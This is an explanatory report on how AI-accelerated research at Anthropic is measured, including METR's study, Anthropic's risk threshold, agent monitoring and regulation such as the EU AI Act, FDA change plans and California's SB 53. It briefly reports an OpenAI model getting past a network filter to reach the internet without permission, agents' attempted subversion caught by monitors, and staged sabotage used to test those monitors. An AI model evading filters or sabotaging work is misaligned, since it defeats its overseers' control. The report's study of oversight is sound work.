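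Delays in finding faults also distort defect rates. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault, and people find half of the remaining faults every three months. After one month they have found about a fifth of the faults, so the recorded defect rate is 2%. After a year it is 9.4%. A company that is rapidly increasing its output has mostly new code, so its defect rate will seem to fall as it speeds up. Comparing changes at the same age avoids this.

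The number of subversion incidents found depends heavily on who is looking for them. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Many of these were probably ordinary overreach rather than attempted subversion. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags one or two per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach a person. If the number of agents doubles and people still see 50 cases a week, the unchanged count may only mean that the reviewers have no time for more.

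Chan and colleagues therefore also propose testing the monitors. The company instructs a model to sabotage work in a copy of its research environment and measures the share of attempts that the monitors catch. If they catch 80%, 40 recorded incidents suggest about 50 real ones, provided real attempts are as easy to spot as staged ones. The test doesn't measure how often a model would try sabotage without instructions. METR has run red-team tests of the internal agent monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this measure is further along than most.

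Permission lists are easy to produce, but the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so without permission, so a list is most useful when someone compares it with an outside log of what agents did. It also helps to compare the list with the data on review time. If the list of actions that need no approval grows while review hours stay flat, people are supervising a smaller share of the work, whatever the company's policy is.

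Anthropic publishes an automation index that rates each area of research from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, and it led 26% of the work by August, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic also reports that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. It wants other companies to publish comparable numbers, but admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

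### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of a company's AI-assisted research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and they interviewed about 15 people. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

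METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

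The strongest objection to the index result comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If a hypothetical index used to rise 10 points a year and then rises 19 in a year, it seems to be rising 1.9 times as fast. If five of those points came from a one-off jump, the underlying rise is only 1.4 times as fast, which is Ord's estimate for Anthropic.

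METR, which saw the data on computing power, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. These points partly answer Ord, but readers have to take them on trust.

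Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is catching up with competitors. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR doesn't know whether messier work has sped up as much. However, METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it isn't confident in that forecast.

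METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits this estimate. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and the public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If AI makes 55% of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged,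 their work as a whole gets done only about twice as fast, so the staff average of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 could both be roughly right.

An earlier company figure, a fourfold productivity gain, drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) still runs its own surveys, which it calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and cover questions that are hard to study otherwise.

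### Anthropic's own threshold

Many AI companies promise extra safeguards once their models reach a certain ability. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point where AI speeds up the company's work enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

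Anthropic assesses itself against the threshold in periodic risk reports. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate for this conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

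The survey covered 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had said the model couldn't do a researcher's job, that would have been weak evidence. If 17% of the company's researchers thought it could, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating any important field. An overseer should judge a company's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. A company can be right on poor evidence, but if it keeps using the same kind of evidence, it may not notice when it becomes wrong.

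The next report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. The company's best task-based tests could no longer measure improvements because the models did too well on them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

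METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

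Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on which comparison is used. METR compares the company's current pace with its earlier pace, while the August report compared research with AI to research without it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says so too in the latest filing for its stock market listing, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say what it will do about this, only that it is evaluating the implications.

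A company could avoid much of this ambiguity by deciding beforehand which index and baseline period to use, who does the calculation and how to treat uncertainty, as a team does for the evaluator of a single agent. The treatment of uncertainty matters most. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2, so the data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. Since the safeguards have to be in place before the company reaches the threshold, it would be safer to act when the upper end of the interval passes 2 than to wait for the central estimate to pass it.

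Reports also go out of date faster as progress speeds up. A six-month gap between reports now covers about as much improvement as a one-year gap used to. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, so by the time METR finished, newer systems had overtaken those in the August report.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can test the models it releases. The research group Epoch AI found in public data that several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. But public data lag behind what companies have internally. thezvi points out that someone who looks only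 at released models can argue that Anthropic's progress was steady except for a jump at Mythos, though the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the speed-up comes from AI. For its November study, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. Earlier in the year, METR also examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can verify less of the November study, even though METR had more access for it.

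Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument has some force, since faster competitors would increase the danger METR was studying, but it applies only to publication. A government agency or a second independent evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it supports METR's conclusions. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for the full report.

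METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access and free use of their models, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Under a separate, broader arrangement from October, six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

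UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators on the middle tier can also publish without the company's approval, while those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or end their visit, whereas Anthropic invited METR and set the terms. How much the new arrangement improves on the November study will depend on whether the explanation for a speed-up counts as an architectural detail.

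### Legal duties and systems that change daily

Most existing rules assume that a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it. The broadest of them, the European Union's AI Act, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial changes and monitor the system after its release. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. A self-improving agent could easily meet this requirement, and doing so would help. But a fault introduced in one version may be discovered more than six months later, when the relevant logs may already have been deleted. The article also doesn't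 require a log that the system can't alter, or a second log kept outside the system.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. If the system changes 5.7 times a day, someone who learned its limits a week ago knows a version about forty changes old. A company can solve this by keeping one approved version in service and running the self-modification in a sandbox, because the duty applies to the system people are using.

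Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". The act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented aren't substantial modifications.

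A self-improving agent's developers can't list its future edits, because the agent comes up with them. They could instead describe the limits, such as which files it may edit, which tests each version must pass and which permissions it can never gain. It is unclear whether regulators will accept limits as changes determined in advance. The definition also leaves room for drift, because eighty changes may each have no noticeable effect on compliance and still add up to a system that would fail the original assessment. The provider would have to compare the current version with the one that the assessors examined, as in the earlier comparison with a fixed ancestor.

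A July amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they will seldom apply to the work METR studied, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and an agent that writes research code isn't on the high-risk list. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

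The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed rules for software that changes after approval. Since 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The agency's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
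- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a program that finds broken bones in X-ray images was trained on images from four types of scanner. The plan might allow retraining on images from other types, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures and clears at least 90% of healthy patients on a sealed test set. A version that misses either threshold isn't released. A change that lets the program look for tumours falls outside the plan, because it would give the program a new purpose.

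The law also guards against drift, in which a long series of slightly worse updates becomes the new standard. A manufacturer that wants approval for a later device by comparing it with this one has to use the version the agency authorised, not one altered under the plan.

This approach suits retraining a few times a year. With daily changes, versions that pass the tests by luck would add up, so the plan would need to limit the total chance of such errors across the whole series. The guidance also recommends a limited number of specific changes, which is nearly the opposite of how a self-improving agent works. A plan could still cover one narrow part of such an agent, such as the wording of its prompts.

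California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to covering AI companies' internal work. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally and the risk that a model used this way gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

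An agent that modifies itself as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine makes about 500 changes in three months, and one ten times as fast makes about 5,000. The state can learn from a summary whether the company has a working process, but not whether any particular change was safe. Because the company writes the framework and does the assessment, the state learns mostly what the company already believes. The law also penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers, and these provisions may be its most useful part.

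Developers must report incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring outside a test, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In September, an OpenAI model got past a network filter to ask a chatbot for help. That might not qualify, although it led OpenAI to pause its most capable models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to frontier developers, and METR has published a guide to their main provisions for laboratory staff.

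### Slowing down, standards and reporting

On 12 September, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic had said in June that a halt by one company would only change who leads. It said it would slow down or pause only if other leading companies verifiably did the same, which Tom's Hardware said was obviously not going to happen.

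The condition is reasonable for a single company, but "verifiably" is hard to satisfy. Suppose all the companies agreed to return to their earlier pace and one slowed only from 2 times that pace to 1.5. After eleven weeks of work with internal data, METR's interval for the index still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an evaluator would struggle to prove that the company had broken the agreement. A limit on training compute would be simpler to enforce because computing power is easier to count. But METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so such a limit might leave much of the speed-up in place.

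Other proposals would set standards for every company without limiting the pace of development. A company that pays for careful monitoring is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. Some companies ask for a legal requirement because it would remove that disadvantage. Critics can point out that the best-informed advice on such standards comes from the companies that would have to follow them, and that a rule written for today's agents may not suit next year's. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. UA.News reports that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

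Some critics think the companies already promise enough and should be held to their promises. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to put in place the security it promised to have by the time it crossed its threshold, strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Anthropic could do this without a new law, but nobody outside the company can force it to.

Both slower development and common standards depend on information that governments mostly lack. RAND has found that systematic reporting is missing, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential channels for it, possibly with industry-wide totals. Reporting could start with AI's role in high-stakes decisions and with attempts at subversion, which a company can record without revealing how it trains its models. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a company with far more attempts than the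 rest. If four companies recorded 40, 45, 50 and 400 attempts, the published average would be about 134, and nobody could tell which company needed inspecting. At least one regulator would therefore have to see each company's figures.
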